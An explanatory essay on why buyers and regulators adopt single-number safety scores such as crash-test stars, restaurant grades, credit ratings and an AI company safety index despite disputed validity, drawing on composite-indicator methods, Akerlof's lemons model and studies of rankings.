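# Single-Number Safety Scores: Why Buyers and Regulators Adopt Them Despite Disputed Validity

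## What a single-number safety score is and what makes one valid

A single-number safety score is a judgement of how safe something is, given as a number, star rating or letter grade. Cars, kitchens, hospitals, software and companies can all be scored this way, and a single score may combine dozens of measurements. Buyers and regulators rely on such scores in many fields, including several where specialists dispute the method.

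The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) crash-tests new car models and publishes ratings of one to five stars for shoppers. In New York City, an inspector adds up points for violations in a restaurant's kitchen. Under the New York City Health Department's *How We Score and Grade* (2012), up to 13 points earn an A, 14 to 27 a B and anything above that a C, and the restaurant has to post the letter. Diners can use the letter to decide where to eat, and the city uses the points to schedule the next inspection. More recently, for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had seven outside experts grade nine AI companies. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+. The institute wants the grades to inform policymakers and the public and to put companies under reputational pressure, but it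 is less clear who uses them to make decisions.

### How a score is made

The standard manual on the subject is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It describes ten steps for building indices that rank countries. Building a safety score takes slightly fewer steps. The maker chooses a property, picks indicators of it, measures them, rescales the results, weights them, combines them and usually divides the total into grades. Every step requires a judgment that can't be settled by data alone.

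Social scientists call the property a score is meant to measure a construct, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines as a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, cannot be measured directly. "Safety" is a construct that could mean several things. A safe car could be one that protects its occupants in a crash, avoids the crash, or spares the pedestrian. Crash records can show how often each kind of harm occurs, but not which of them a safety label should cover. This problem is worse for AI. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, run on many models to compare them. Most of the articles defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. The review gives "harmlessness" as one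 example.

Indicators are the observable things that stand in for the property, and choosing them means deciding what to leave out. NHTSA tests frontal crashes, side crashes and rollover because these account for most crashes on American roads. If a test reveals a fuel leak or a door that flies open, the agency attaches a warning symbol to the rating but leaves the concern out of the overall score, so a car can have many stars and a warning at once. Sometimes the maker of a score can only use a distant stand-in. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that nobody evaluates the biological risk of an AI model by carrying out an attack. Evaluators instead test whether the model could supply relevant information, or whether it shortens the planning.

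Someone must then set the measurement conditions. NHTSA's frontal test sends the car into a fixed barrier at 35 miles per hour, with a dummy the size of an average man in the driver's seat and one the size of a small woman in the front passenger seat. Changing the speed or the dummies would make it a different test, and the results of this test cannot show that it was the right one to run.

Raw results come in different units (probabilities of injury, points, percentages), so the maker rescales them before adding them up. Ranking is the simplest method, but it discards the distances between products. The min-max method subtracts the lowest value observed and divides by the range, which puts everything between 0 and 1 but lets a single extreme product stretch the scale for all the others. A maker can also measure distance from a reference point, which is again the maker's choice. In NHTSA's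 ratings, five stars mean a risk of injury much lower than the average across the vehicle fleet.

### Weights, and the rule for combining

The OECD handbook says that weights "are essentially value judgements", whatever technique produces them. Equal weights imply that every component matters equally, and the handbook warns that they may disguise the lack of any empirical basis. Giving every indicator the same weight can also make topics count unequally, since a topic with ten indicators then outweighs a topic with four. NHTSA comes closer than most to taking its weights from data, because it weights each type of crash by its share of real-world injuries, but someone still had to choose to count injuries rather than, say, deaths.

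In an invented example, two products are each scored from 0 to 100 on two components. Product A scores 90 and 50, and product B scores 68 and 70.

| Rule | Product A | Product B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 70 | 69 | A |
| Average, weights 0.4 and 0.6 | 66 | 69.2 | B |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 67.1 | 69.0 | B |
| Lowest component only | 50 | 68 | B |

The products are the same in every row. With equal weights, A wins by one point. If a tenth of the total weight moves from the first component to the second, B wins by more than three. A leads only while the first component carries more than about 47.6% of the weight, so a score maker who thought the second component slightly more important would get the opposite ranking. Rescaling could also change the result. If these were the only two products on the market, the min-max method would give A component scores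 of 1 and 0 and B scores of 0 and 1, and equal weights would produce a tie.

The geometric mean in the third row keeps the weights equal but multiplies the two scores and takes the square root, so a weak component lowers the total more than it would in an ordinary average. In the handbook's example, indicators of 21, 1, 1 and 1 have the same average as four sixes, but their geometric mean is 2.14 instead of 6. Raising one of the ones to a two increases the first geometric mean by 19%, whereas raising a six to a seven increases the second by only 4%. A geometric mean therefore gives a company much more reason to improve its worst component than an ordinary average does.

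Euro NCAP (2026), the European crash-test programme, goes further and applies what it calls the worst score principle. It scores each car in four stages (safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash), and the weakest stage determines the car's star rating. Five stars require at least 80% in every stage, four stars require 70%, and so on, although the limits are softer in 2026 and 2027. If the two components were stages, product A would get two stars and product B three under the full thresholds.

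Strong results can still offset weak ones within a single stage. The motoring-club magazine Autotouring examined the BMW iX3's five-star rating and found that its crash-protection score of 86% included 64% for protecting pedestrians and cyclists and 17% for protecting the pelvis. Other points in the same stage made up the difference. Euro NCAP partially guards against this. According to *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*, a car that scores zero for an occupant's head, neck, chest or abdomen cannot receive five stars, whatever its total.

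The last step is to convert the score into a grade, which deliberately discards information. Kitchens with 13 and 14 points get different grades, while kitchens with 14 and 27 points get the same one. In the AI Safety Index, OpenAI's 2.28 and Google DeepMind's 2.01 both became a C, although OpenAI was just short of the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+. In a statement about its New Car Assessment Program, NHTSA presents this loss as a strength. The agency draws no distinctions above five stars, the highest rating, so no five-star car may count as the "safest".

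Despite these objections, the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* still supports composite scores. It accepts that there is no objective way to set weights, as long as the maker is open about the whole process, and recommends recalculating the score under other defensible choices to see whether the ranking holds. In its worked example, an index of technological achievement, Finland came first under every method tried. South Korea's rank depended partly on the weights, moving from fifth under equal weights to second under weights from an expert-comparison method.

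### Validity and reliability

Even a carefully produced score can be a poor guide, and the different ways this can happen call for different checks.

A score has construct validity if it measures the property it is meant to measure. A reasoning test lacks it if a model can solve the logic puzzle but lose the mark for formatting the answer wrongly, an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025). The classic check, which goes back to the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl in 1955, is whether tests of one property agree with each other more than with tests of other properties. If two benchmarks are both meant to measure a model's refusal of harmful requests but rank the same models in unrelated orders, at least one of them is measuring something else. Only 53.4% of the benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered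 any evidence of construct validity.

A safety score has predictive validity if better scores go with fewer accidents or harms later. Crash-test star ratings would lack it if people in five-star cars died as often as people in three-star cars in comparable crashes. Checking this requires records of real harm after the scoring, and without them the question stays open however good the test looks.

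A score is reliable if repeating the measurement, or changing the assessor, gives the same result. A restaurant grade is unreliable if two inspectors visit the same kitchen on the same morning and one gives it 13 points and the other 20. Human judgement is the usual source of unreliability. CSET describes a study of AI and the planning of biological attacks in which the participants' own expertise was more likely to affect their success than access to a language model was. When the reviewers of the 445 benchmarks coded 46 of the articles twice, their agreement averaged only 0.524 on a scale where 0 is roughly what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Error bars help show how reliable a score is, but only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

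High reliability alone is weak evidence that a score is valid. If someone graded AI companies by the number of pages in their safety policies, any two assessors would agree on the count every year, but it would measure the length of the policies rather than the safety of the companies.

The less obvious form of this mistake is misreading the results of a sound test. A frontal crash into a fixed barrier represents a collision between two vehicles of the same weight, so NHTSA allows comparisons of frontal and overall stars only between vehicles of the same class whose weights are within 250 pounds of each other. A shopper therefore can't use these stars to decide whether a 4,500-pound SUV is safer than a 3,000-pound sedan, even if repeating both tests would give identical results. A score can be valid for one purpose and worthless for another, so its validity has to be judged for each use.

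### Cited, used, required

Scores also differ in their degree of adoption, which the phrase "widely adopted" leaves unclear. A score is cited when people mention it, used when people consider it in making a decision, and required when a rule or contract makes it mandatory.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cited the AI Safety Index when it reported Anthropic's C+. Many such articles would be good evidence that the index gets attention, but no evidence that any customer chose one model over another because of the grade.

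To show that a score is used, one has to find a decision that a different score would have changed. New York City's restaurant inspections are a clear case. Under the schedule in the city Health Department's *Food Service Establishments*, a restaurant that scores below 14 on its first inspection waits 11 to 13 months for its next round, while one that scores 28 or more waits three to five months. The department also waives the penalties from an inspection that ends below 14 points. Elsewhere, the evidence would have to come from purchase records or tender files, which are harder to get than headlines.

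A requirement is the easiest of the three to establish, because one can read the rule. AAA's *Safety Ratings*, from the American motoring club, dates the duty to put the stars on new-car window stickers to 2006. That rule requires only display. A manufacturer may sell a car that NHTSA never rated, provided the car meets the federal safety standards. Buyers may ignore the sticker, so a required score can go unused. They can also base contracts on a score that no law mentions. Evidence of uptake, whatever its degree, does not show whether a score is valid.

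### Three views of the dispute

The dispute over summary figures is older than AI. The OECD handbook quotes a 2004 description of two camps. "Aggregators" think a summary figure can be meaningful and know that it attracts the press and policymakers, while "non-aggregators" would stop at the list of indicators because they find the weights arbitrary. The handbook does not settle the dispute. The same argument about safety has produced three views.

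One view is that a rough common score is better than none, because people have to choose anyway and would otherwise have less to go on. A second is that buyers and regulators adopt scores because they are easy to use and easy to defend afterwards, largely regardless of accuracy. A third is that an unvalidated score misleads the people who rely on it and can leave them worse off than having no score. The second view is about why scores are adopted, so it could be true alongside either of the others, but the first and third contradict each other for any given score.

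Evidence on three questions can help decide between them. The first is whether the score predicts harm. The second is whether publishing it reduces harm, which is a separate question because a crude grade might still frighten restaurants into cleaning their kitchens, and an accurate one might go unread. The third is whether people without the score would use a better measurement or rely on the salesman's word.

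## The view that a rough common score is better than none

Defenders of single-number scores can concede most of the technical objections to them. They argue that without a score, buyers go by price, brand or the salesman's assurances, and that over time this changes which products are on sale.

### How hidden quality drives out safe products

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) asked what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. In his main example, used cars, an owner has a good idea whether a car is a "lemon" (a bad car), but a buyer can't tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, who keep them. The cars still on sale are then worse on average, so buyers offer less and more owners keep their cars. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), which gave Akerlof and two others that year's economics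 prize, called the article probably the most important single contribution to the economics of information.

In the extreme case nobody trades at all. Akerlof imagined cars whose quality ranges evenly from 0 to 2, where a car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. Every car ought to change hands. But at any price p in that range, only the owners whose cars are worth p or less to them will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. That is worth 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, to a buyer, which is less than the price, so nobody buys.

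The same thing can happen with safety. In a hypothetical market of 100 products, 50 are safe, 50 are unsafe, and buyers can't tell them apart. Safe products cost 80 to supply and unsafe ones cost 40. Buyers value a safe product at 100 and an unsafe one at 50, and they compete until the price reaches a product's expected value, which is 75 at first. Suppliers of safe products can't cover their costs at that price, so they leave. Once buyers notice, the price falls to 50. Nobody sells safe products anymore, even though buyers would have paid more than 80 for one if they could have identified it.

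Publishing a score that sorts the products into two grades may bring the safe suppliers back, even if the score isn't very good. The table assumes that the score errs equally often on safe and unsafe products, and that suppliers can see their grade before deciding whether to sell.

| Products graded correctly | Safe share of the top grade | What buyers pay for the top grade | Safe products sold |
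|---|---|---|---|
| No score | – | – | 0 |
| 60% | 60% | 80 | 30 |
| 80% | 80% | 90 | 40 |
| 100% | 100% | 100 | 50 |

A score that is wrong about one product in five still brings 40 of the 50 safe products back to the market. It is unfair to the ten safe suppliers that get the lower grade, and it lets ten unsafe suppliers charge a price they don't deserve. A defender would say that these harms are real but that the market was worse without a score.

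The break-even point of 60% is too low for suppliers who have to invest before they know their grade. Car makers, for example, have to design a car before anyone crash-tests it. If the score is right with probability a, a safe supplier in this market sells at 50 + 50a with probability a and at 100 − 50a with probability 1 − a. The expected price covers the cost of 80 only once a reaches about 72%. The required accuracy also depends on the mix of products. If only 20 of the 100 products were safe, even suppliers who knew their grade in advance would need a score that was right about 86% of the time.

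Akerlof also showed that trade survives if buyers and sellers share the same estimate of each car's quality, even an uncertain one. This helps the defenders of rough scores, because it means that the harm comes from unequal knowledge rather than from imprecision alone. But a public score only narrows the gap in knowledge, since the supplier usually still knows things that the tester missed. The argument also assumes that such a gap exists. If AI developers can predict their models' behavior no better than their customers can, safe developers have no private knowledge that would make them withdraw from the market, though they still have little reason to spend money on safety that nobody can see.

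Akerlof's article doesn't show how often markets really unravel like this. He said he chose cars as his example because they were easy to understand. The nearest thing to data in the article is a 1956 American survey in which 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, against 31% of those over 65. He thought insurers were wary of older applicants because those willing to pay a high price would tend to be sick. That fits the model, but Akerlof also noted that most medical insurance came through group policies for people in work, which could explain much of the drop.

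### Why a score and not a guarantee

Markets have other ways of dealing with hidden quality. Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names, restaurant chains and the licensing of doctors and barbers. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, and disappointed customers can punish a brand by no longer buying it.

Experience and refunds protect buyers less well against unsafe products than against bad hamburgers. A diner knows within minutes whether a hamburger was bad, but most people who buy a car with weak crash protection never have a crash that would expose it. For those who do, a refund can't make up for the harm. A common test can reveal the weakness before anyone is hurt.

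Buyers who have no score also rely on other signals. In one of Akerlof's examples, an employer who can't judge applicants individually uses race as a stand-in for their schooling and abilities. Good schools could provide a better indicator by grading their students, who would then have a reason to study because they would be rewarded individually rather than according to their group's average. Similarly, without a score, cautious buyers will choose a famous software firm over a small competitor, however careful the small firm is.

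Akerlof added that the certifier has to be credible. Grades from a school that employers distrust do little for its good students. He also warned that institutions large enough to vouch for quality can accumulate power, with bad consequences. If one organisation's grade decides who can sell, a mistake by that organisation affects every buyer at once.

One objection from economics is that suppliers can be expected to disclose how safe their products are without any public scheme. The supplier of the safest product gains by proving it. Buyers then assume that the silent suppliers are worse, which gives the second safest a reason to disclose too, and so on until only the worst stay silent. But this requires buyers to believe the proof and be able to compare it across suppliers. If every supplier designs its own test, each can choose one that its product passes. The objection is therefore stronger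 against making scores compulsory than against having a common score.

### What defenders claim beyond the lemons argument

Supporters also argue that a common score saves work. If 1,000 buyers each spent a day testing each of ten products, the testing would take 10,000 days, while one tester could do it in ten. Most buyers wouldn't test the products themselves, so in practice the score gives them test results they would otherwise lack.

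Defenders also expect suppliers to compete on safety if products are scored. In the invented market, making an unsafe product safe costs a supplier an extra 40. The supplier then earns an extra 50 under a perfect score, but nothing extra without a score.

Publicity can put pressure on suppliers even if buyers never look at the score. The American Prospect's *Sunlight Solution*, a review of a book on disclosure, describes how disclosure can lead to improvement either through consumers making smarter purchases or through the press and citizen groups publicising failures and pushing for change. The second route needs only a few attentive readers and a company that wants to avoid bad publicity. The Future of Life Institute is relying on this route with its AI Safety Index.

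Finally, outsiders can criticise a published method, which its maker can then fix, but they cannot check a purchasing manager's private impression. This is probably the best reply to the objection that a score should wait until it is valid, because its faults may never come to light unless it is published.

### When disclosure works

Governments have often required organisations to publish specific facts for a specific purpose, such as preventing injuries. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) compared fifteen American and three international policies of this kind, calling the approach "targeted transparency" to distinguish it from general rights to see government records. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) observed that governments increasingly turn to such policies when rules, taxes or subsidies prove impractical. The Affordable Care Act's requirement to post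 calories on menus, for example, was meant to get both restaurants and diners to help reduce obesity.

Fung and colleagues began as sceptics and became what they call pragmatists after finding that some of the policies were costly failures and others clearly worked. The policies worked when the information became part of decisions that people were already making. Buyers must get facts they want, when and where they can act on them. Suppliers must then notice that buyers are acting differently and find it worthwhile to respond. A policy can fail at any of these steps, even if the information is accurate.

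Their example of a break is itself a simple rating. In 2002 the Bush administration introduced a colour-coded scale of terrorist threats so that agencies, businesses and the public could take precautions at each level. When the level rose, millions of Americans didn't know what to do, and late-night comedians were soon joking about the scale. Fung and colleagues worried that people who had learned to ignore the threat level would also ignore a real warning. A restaurant grade is no more sophisticated, but a diner who sees a C on the door can walk to the next restaurant. A rough score is therefore better than none only when people have a decision they can use it to make.

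The Transparency Policy Project lists further obstacles, including the limits of what people can take in, firms that game the system, and a lack of real choice. A single grade is easier to take in, which is a large part of its appeal, but it doesn't give people more choice. A hospital rating is of little use to a patient in an ambulance. Similarly, when the best AI company in the Future of Life Institute's index has a C+, a buyer can avoid the worst companies but can't find one with an A.

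*Full Disclosure* found that transparency systems were more likely to weaken than to improve, which counts against the hope that a rough score will get better with time. The systems that grew stronger had well-organised groups representing users, benefits for at least some of the disclosing organisations, and content that people could understand. In the lemons argument, safe suppliers benefit from disclosure, so they should want a stricter test. Whether they outweigh the suppliers who would lose by it depends on politics. American companies and their critics had lobbied for decades over how to report stock options before Enron, an energy trader, collapsed in 2001 after hiding huge losses from investors. Enron was subject to the country's oldest and most trusted disclosure system, so detailed reporting can mislead people too.

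### What the makers of an AI score hope for

AI buyers are in roughly the position Akerlof described. Most public data on the safety of AI models comes from the developers' own evaluations, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on a new set of independent tests. The startup Gray Swan launched those tests on 1 December 2026. They are meant, according to the report, to help developers set common safety standards and to help businesses judge the risk of deploying a particular model.

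Gray Swan describes its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* as "a public record of how frontier AI models behave on safety tests". The company's researchers write the tests, run new models on them and publish every result. The tracker gives a separate figure for each kind of hazard and no overall grade, so a buyer who wants one number has to pick one hazard or choose weights and combine the figures. Gray Swan also invites reports of errors and keeps a public log of changes, as the argument about correction requires.

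Whitehead (2026) reported in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes for a "race to the top". In such a race, suppliers would compete on safety once customers could see it. Kolter also had in mind buyers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These buyers can use independent results because a firm that runs a model on its own machines can't leave the safeguards to the developer. But the race was only a hope when the tracker launched. As a startup, Gray Swan also has its own reasons for wanting people to quote its tests, and it offers journalists press kits with charts and logos.

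### What has to be true of the score

A rough common score is better than none only if it is right more often than the buyer's own guess, so the standard it has to meet varies with the buyer. Suppose an experienced fleet manager can tell safe from unsafe vehicles 70% of the time, and a public score is right 65% of the time. Deferring to the score would make the manager's choices worse. A manager who weighed both sensibly would follow their own judgement whenever the two disagreed, and would use the score mainly as a prompt to look again. A first-time buyer who is guessing at random gains a lot from the same score. A regulator that required everyone to follow it would improve the first-time buyer's choices but worsen the manager's.

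The score's errors also must not favour the least safe suppliers. Testers can reduce random errors by repeating the test. If a test is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority verdict of three tests is right about 90% of the time. But repetition doesn't help with a loophole, because a product that exploits it will pass all three tests.

Loopholes also get worse as the score becomes more important. In the invented market with a score that is right 80% of the time, a top grade is worth 40 more than a low one, and making an unsafe product safe costs 40. A supplier therefore does better with any trick that earns the grade for less, such as reinforcing only the part of the car that hits the barrier or training an AI model on the test questions. If all 50 unsafe suppliers find such a trick, the top grade covers 40 safe products and 50 unsafe ones, and is worth about 72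 to anyone who knows about the tricks. At that price, the safe suppliers can't cover their costs and leave, just as they did when there was no score. Buyers who haven't noticed go on paying 90 for products worth 50, which leaves them worse off than with no score.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem* that when organisations use algorithms to make decisions, their duty to disclose should depend on how accurate the algorithms' stand-in measures are and on the pattern of those measures' errors. They also warn that decision-makers often cite gaming as a reason for secrecy when secrecy serves their own interests.

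The maker of a safety score has to choose between guarding against gaming and allowing outside review. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of models' training data. This is a sensible precaution, but outsiders then can't check whether the questions are any good, and the case for publishing a rough score relied partly on their being able to correct it.

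## The view that scores are adopted because they are easy to use and to defend

The lemons argument explains why buyers want a score, but not why they choose a particular one or keep using it after specialists have attacked its method. Sociologists and legal scholars argue that scores spread largely because they save work, settle arguments and protect the people who rely on them, which a score can do even if it predicts very little.

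### Officials who expect a challenge

In *Trust in Numbers*, the historian Theodore Porter (1995) argued that government officials turn to numbers mostly in response to outsiders' distrust, rather than to copy the success of numbers in the natural sciences. Officials who expect a hostile hearing cannot rely on their own judgement, as widely respected officials can. They need a rule that gives the same answer whoever applies it, so that nobody can put the result down to favouritism.

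One of Porter's main cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and levees. A 1936 law let the federal government pay for flood-control works only if the benefits exceeded the costs. Railways, power companies and rival agencies had reasons to dispute the Corps' figures, and its methods became more uniform and elaborate under that pressure. French state engineers also calculated a great deal, but their elite training and secure position left them freer to use their own judgment.

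A purchasing manager can face the same pressure. In an invented example, she makes a bad purchase 8% of the time when she uses her own judgement and 10% of the time when she follows a public score. Her superiors give her 10 points of blame for a bad purchase if she trusted herself, but only 4 if she followed the score. Her expected blame is 0.8 points if she trusts herself and 0.4 if she follows the score, so she follows the score, and her employer ends up with more bad purchases. The employer could instead judge her only by how her purchases turn out, but serious accidents are usually too rare to show whether one manager chooses well.

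Porter's evidence is historical, so we can't use it to estimate how often this happens. It also fits regulators and corporate buyers better than it fits someone choosing a family car, who has to justify the choice to few people.

### Adding up, checking and copying

Someone has to combine things that have no common unit into a single number before anyone can use that number to defend a decision. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens called this commensuration in *Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998). A hospital with few infections and a hospital with fast emergency care differ in kind, but once both have a score out of 100, the difference between them becomes a number of points. People who know little about hospitals can then compare them, which is a large part of the scores' appeal.

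Commensuration also hides choices, such as the weights, from anyone who sees only the total. Some people reject commensuration altogether, as did the Yavapai residents in Espeland's work on a proposed dam in Arizona, who refused to put a price on their ancestral land. Many people might also resist weighing the protection of car occupants against the protection of pedestrians if they had to do it openly, but few object to a star rating that combines the two.

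In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power studied how auditing in Britain spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors could rarely judge the teaching or treatment, so they checked whether the organisation had a system for managing quality. Organisations responded by producing the records that auditors knew how to check. Power thought that much of this activity produced reassurance, and that few people asked whether the services had improved. Scoring companies on their safety policies carries the same risk, because a policy is much easier to check than the conduct it is supposed to govern.

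Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, gave three reasons why organisations in the same field come to look alike. Laws and powerful customers force organisations into the same practices, professionals with the same training carry those practices from one employer to the next, and organisations that don't know what works copy others that seem successful. An insurer that doesn't know how to judge software security, for example, may well use whatever the other insurers use.

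Copying can be sensible if the first adopter tested the score carefully, because the second benefits from that work without repeating it. But if the first adopter chose at random and nine firms copied it, the ten users provide no more evidence of validity than one.

These four works explain why buyers and regulators could choose a poor score over a better one, but they don't show that this happens. None of them compares the adoption of accurate and inaccurate scores that are otherwise alike.

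### Credit ratings and the regulatory license

The legal version of the argument comes from finance. A credit rating is a letter grade for how likely a borrower is to repay, from AAA at the top to D for default. John Moody introduced such ratings for American railroad bonds in 1909. Regulators began to rely on them in the 1930s, and much more heavily from the mid-1970s, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and other agencies wrote the grades of a few approved rating firms into their rules. One rule required money market funds, which invest in short-term debt, to keep 97% of their holdings in securities with a top short-term rating.

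Partnoy (1999), in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*, argued that these rules had changed what the agencies were selling. He called the new product a "regulatory license", because a private firm now decided who met a legal requirement. Suppose a company wants to borrow $100 million, and a high grade lets it sell bonds to funds that the law would otherwise bar from buying them. If the extra demand lowers the interest rate by half a percentage point, the company saves $500,000 a year. It would save the same amount if the agency had assigned the grade at random, because the funds need the grade to comply with the law, whatever they think of its accuracy.

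According to Partnoy, this explains how the agencies could prosper while their ratings became less and less informative to investors. Thomas McGuire, an executive at Moody's, also criticized the use of ratings in regulation, telling an SEC audience in 1995 that it was a "chronic sickness" in his own business.

The obvious objection is that lower-rated debt does default more often. A 1958 study of bonds from 1900 to 1943 found a default rate of 10% for debt that Moody's had rated Aaa, its top grade, and over 40% for debt rated Ba. Partnoy replied that agencies often downgrade a borrower after the bad news is public, so a rating can track defaults without giving investors new information. A downgrade may also help cause the borrower's trouble by making borrowing more expensive. He recommended that regulators instead use credit spreads, the extra interest the market demands from risky borrowers.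 By his reasoning, predictive validity is not enough, and a score must predict harm better than the information people already have.

The license can't explain why investors used ratings in the early decades, though, before any regulator asked for them. *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* (Partnoy, 2017) attributes this early use partly to the simplicity of a common standard.

After the financial crisis of 2007–08, in which securities built on risky mortgages collapsed despite AAA ratings, Congress tried to withdraw the license. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to replace references to ratings in their rules with suitable substitutes. Partnoy thought the bank regulators had done this best. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, told banks to investigate for themselves whether a borrower could pay. Banks could still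 look at ratings, but they had to consider and document other factors. The SEC dropped the ratings test for money market funds and instead required each fund's board to judge that a security carried minimal credit risk.

Much of the reliance on credit ratings survived Dodd-Frank. In 2017 federal law still required investment-grade ratings (BBB− or better) from two agencies for certain loans to highway and water projects. The Federal Communications Commission had adopted a new rule with a BBB− threshold in 2016. Dodd-Frank didn't apply to state law or the international standards for bank capital. CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, increased its reliance on ratings in late 2015.

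Moody's shares gained about 355% between the signing of Dodd-Frank and January 2017, against about 112% for the S&P 500 index. Partnoy counts this as evidence that the reform failed. He calls reliance on ratings "sticky" because people who have organised their work around a measure find it hard to stop using it. But the shares could also have risen this much simply because investors find ratings useful. Telling these explanations apart would require a market in which every rule that mentions ratings had been removed, and Dodd-Frank didn't create one.

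### When the rank changes and the quality doesn't

It is just as hard to tell whether consumers respond to a score or to the quality it is meant to measure. A hospital that climbs a ranking has probably improved, and patients may have heard about the improvement from their doctors. Two studies of rankings in the American magazine *U.S. News & World Report* found ways to separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of quality.

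The magazine ranks the top 40 to 50 hospitals in each of several specialties. During the years studied, it combined a survey of doctors, death rates and other hospital data into a score, with the best hospital set at 100%. It ranked the hospitals by score and printed both the rank and the score. In *Reacting to Rankings*, Pope (2008) used both figures to study patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers Americans over 65. These patients suited the study because their insurance let them choose freely among hospitals and hospitals couldn't adjust the price. Each of the 446 observations covered one specialty at one hospital in one year between 1994 and 2004, and nearly half came from California.

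Pope compared each hospital's specialty with itself over time:

log(patients) = hospital-specialty effect + year effect + β × last year's rank

The hospital-specialty effect controls for everything permanent about a hospital, such as its location, and the year effect controls for changes that affected all hospitals. The coefficient β was 0.0088, so moving up one place was associated with about 0.9% more non-emergency patients. In the published version, Pope (2009) estimated that rank changes shifted the average hospital's non-emergency Medicare volume by 5% from year to year.

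Two checks suggest that the ranking itself caused this. Emergency patients, who have little time to consult a magazine, showed no significant response. An upcoming change in rank also had no significant effect. The data behind each ranking were one to three years old at publication, so if patients had noticed the improvements for themselves, their numbers should have risen before the magazine came out.

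The most relevant test for single-number scores is whether rank affects patients' choices when the underlying score is held constant. In 1997 the University of California's San Francisco hospital ranked 6th for digestive disorders and its Los Angeles hospital 7th. A year later San Francisco's score had fallen and it ranked 8th, while Los Angeles was still 7th. Between 2002 and 2003 the gap between their scores changed by the same amount, but neither rank moved. Patients who cared about the measured quality should have reacted equally to both changes. Across the whole sample, Pope found that moving up one place still brought about 1.0% more patients after he controlled for the score, with a standard error of 0.3 points, so patients were following the rank even though the magazine printed the more informative score next to it.

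The patients' doctors may have chosen the hospital, since the data don't show who did. Hospitals also advertise their ranks, which may account for some of the effect. The sample was small enough that only heart care showed a significant effect when each specialty was analyzed separately.

The magazine gave reputation, mortality and the other data a third of the weight each, but reputation varied far more between hospitals than death rates did. Pope found that in the 2000 ranking, reputation explained over 95% of the differences in the final score and death rates less than 1%. Patients who followed the ranking were therefore largely following a poll of doctors, though the score appeared to measure more than that.

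The ranking still has some value, since reputation evidently carries some information. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, summarised a study of heart attack patients that compared the 50 top-ranked heart hospitals with 3,813 unranked ones. The ranked hospitals had lower death rates after adjustment for differences between their patients. But the study compared only ranked with unranked hospitals, so it doesn't show that the differences of a single place that Pope's patients reacted to were meaningful.

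Luca and Smith (2013), in *Salience in Quality Disclosure*, found an even cleaner contrast in the magazine's college rankings. Qian (2012), in *Quality Disclosure, Limited Attention and the Availability Heuristic*, describes the design of an earlier version of the study, which covered the top 50 national universities in the 1991 to 2001 editions. Before the 1996 edition, the magazine numbered only the first 25 and listed the next 25 alphabetically. From 1996 it numbered all 50. Both formats gave readers data on the colleges' quality, so the change isolates the effect of putting the colleges in order.

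When the magazine listed the colleges alphabetically, their position in its assessment had no effect on applications, even though readers had the quality data and an explanation of the method. Once the magazine printed explicit ranks, moving up one place raised applications by about 1% (2.07% in an earlier version of Luca and Smith's study). *Perceptions of Institutional Quality* (Meyer, Hanson and Hickman, 2017) explains that Luca and Smith used changes in the magazine's method to rule out the colleges' own improvements as the cause. When the magazine revises its formula, a college can gain or lose places without changing.

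Both studies show that a rank changes behaviour even when the underlying information is the same. They don't show that accuracy is irrelevant to users. A student who reads the rank instead of weighing 15 indicators may be sensibly saving time, on the assumption that the magazine's weights are no worse than the student's own. The studies also concern individuals choosing colleges and hospitals, so they provide little evidence about why a regulator writes a score into a rule.

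### Nine adoption features

The sociology, the history of credit ratings and the ranking studies together describe nine properties, other than accuracy, that make a score easy to adopt.

| Adoption feature | How it helps a score spread | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One ordered scale | Readers see what is ahead without choosing weights | Direct |
| Comparison across suppliers | Buyers choose between rivals, so a figure for one supplier alone settles little | Suggestive |
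| Low cost | People who would never pay for a test will glance at a free grade | Inferred |
| No need for the supplier's cooperation | The issuer can cover firms that would rather stay out | Inferred |
| An issuer that looks independent | Buyers discount what sellers claim about themselves | Inferred |
| A cut-off that fits a rule | A rule-writer can copy the threshold and an inspector can check it in seconds | Direct for readers' attention, documentary for rules |
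| A record that defends the decision | After a failure, the user can point to the score | Inferred |
| Use by others already | Anyone who switches alone loses comparability and has to explain why | Documentary |
| A name that survives changes of method | Habits, rules and contracts refer to the name, so the formula can change beneath it | Direct for readers, inferred for rules |

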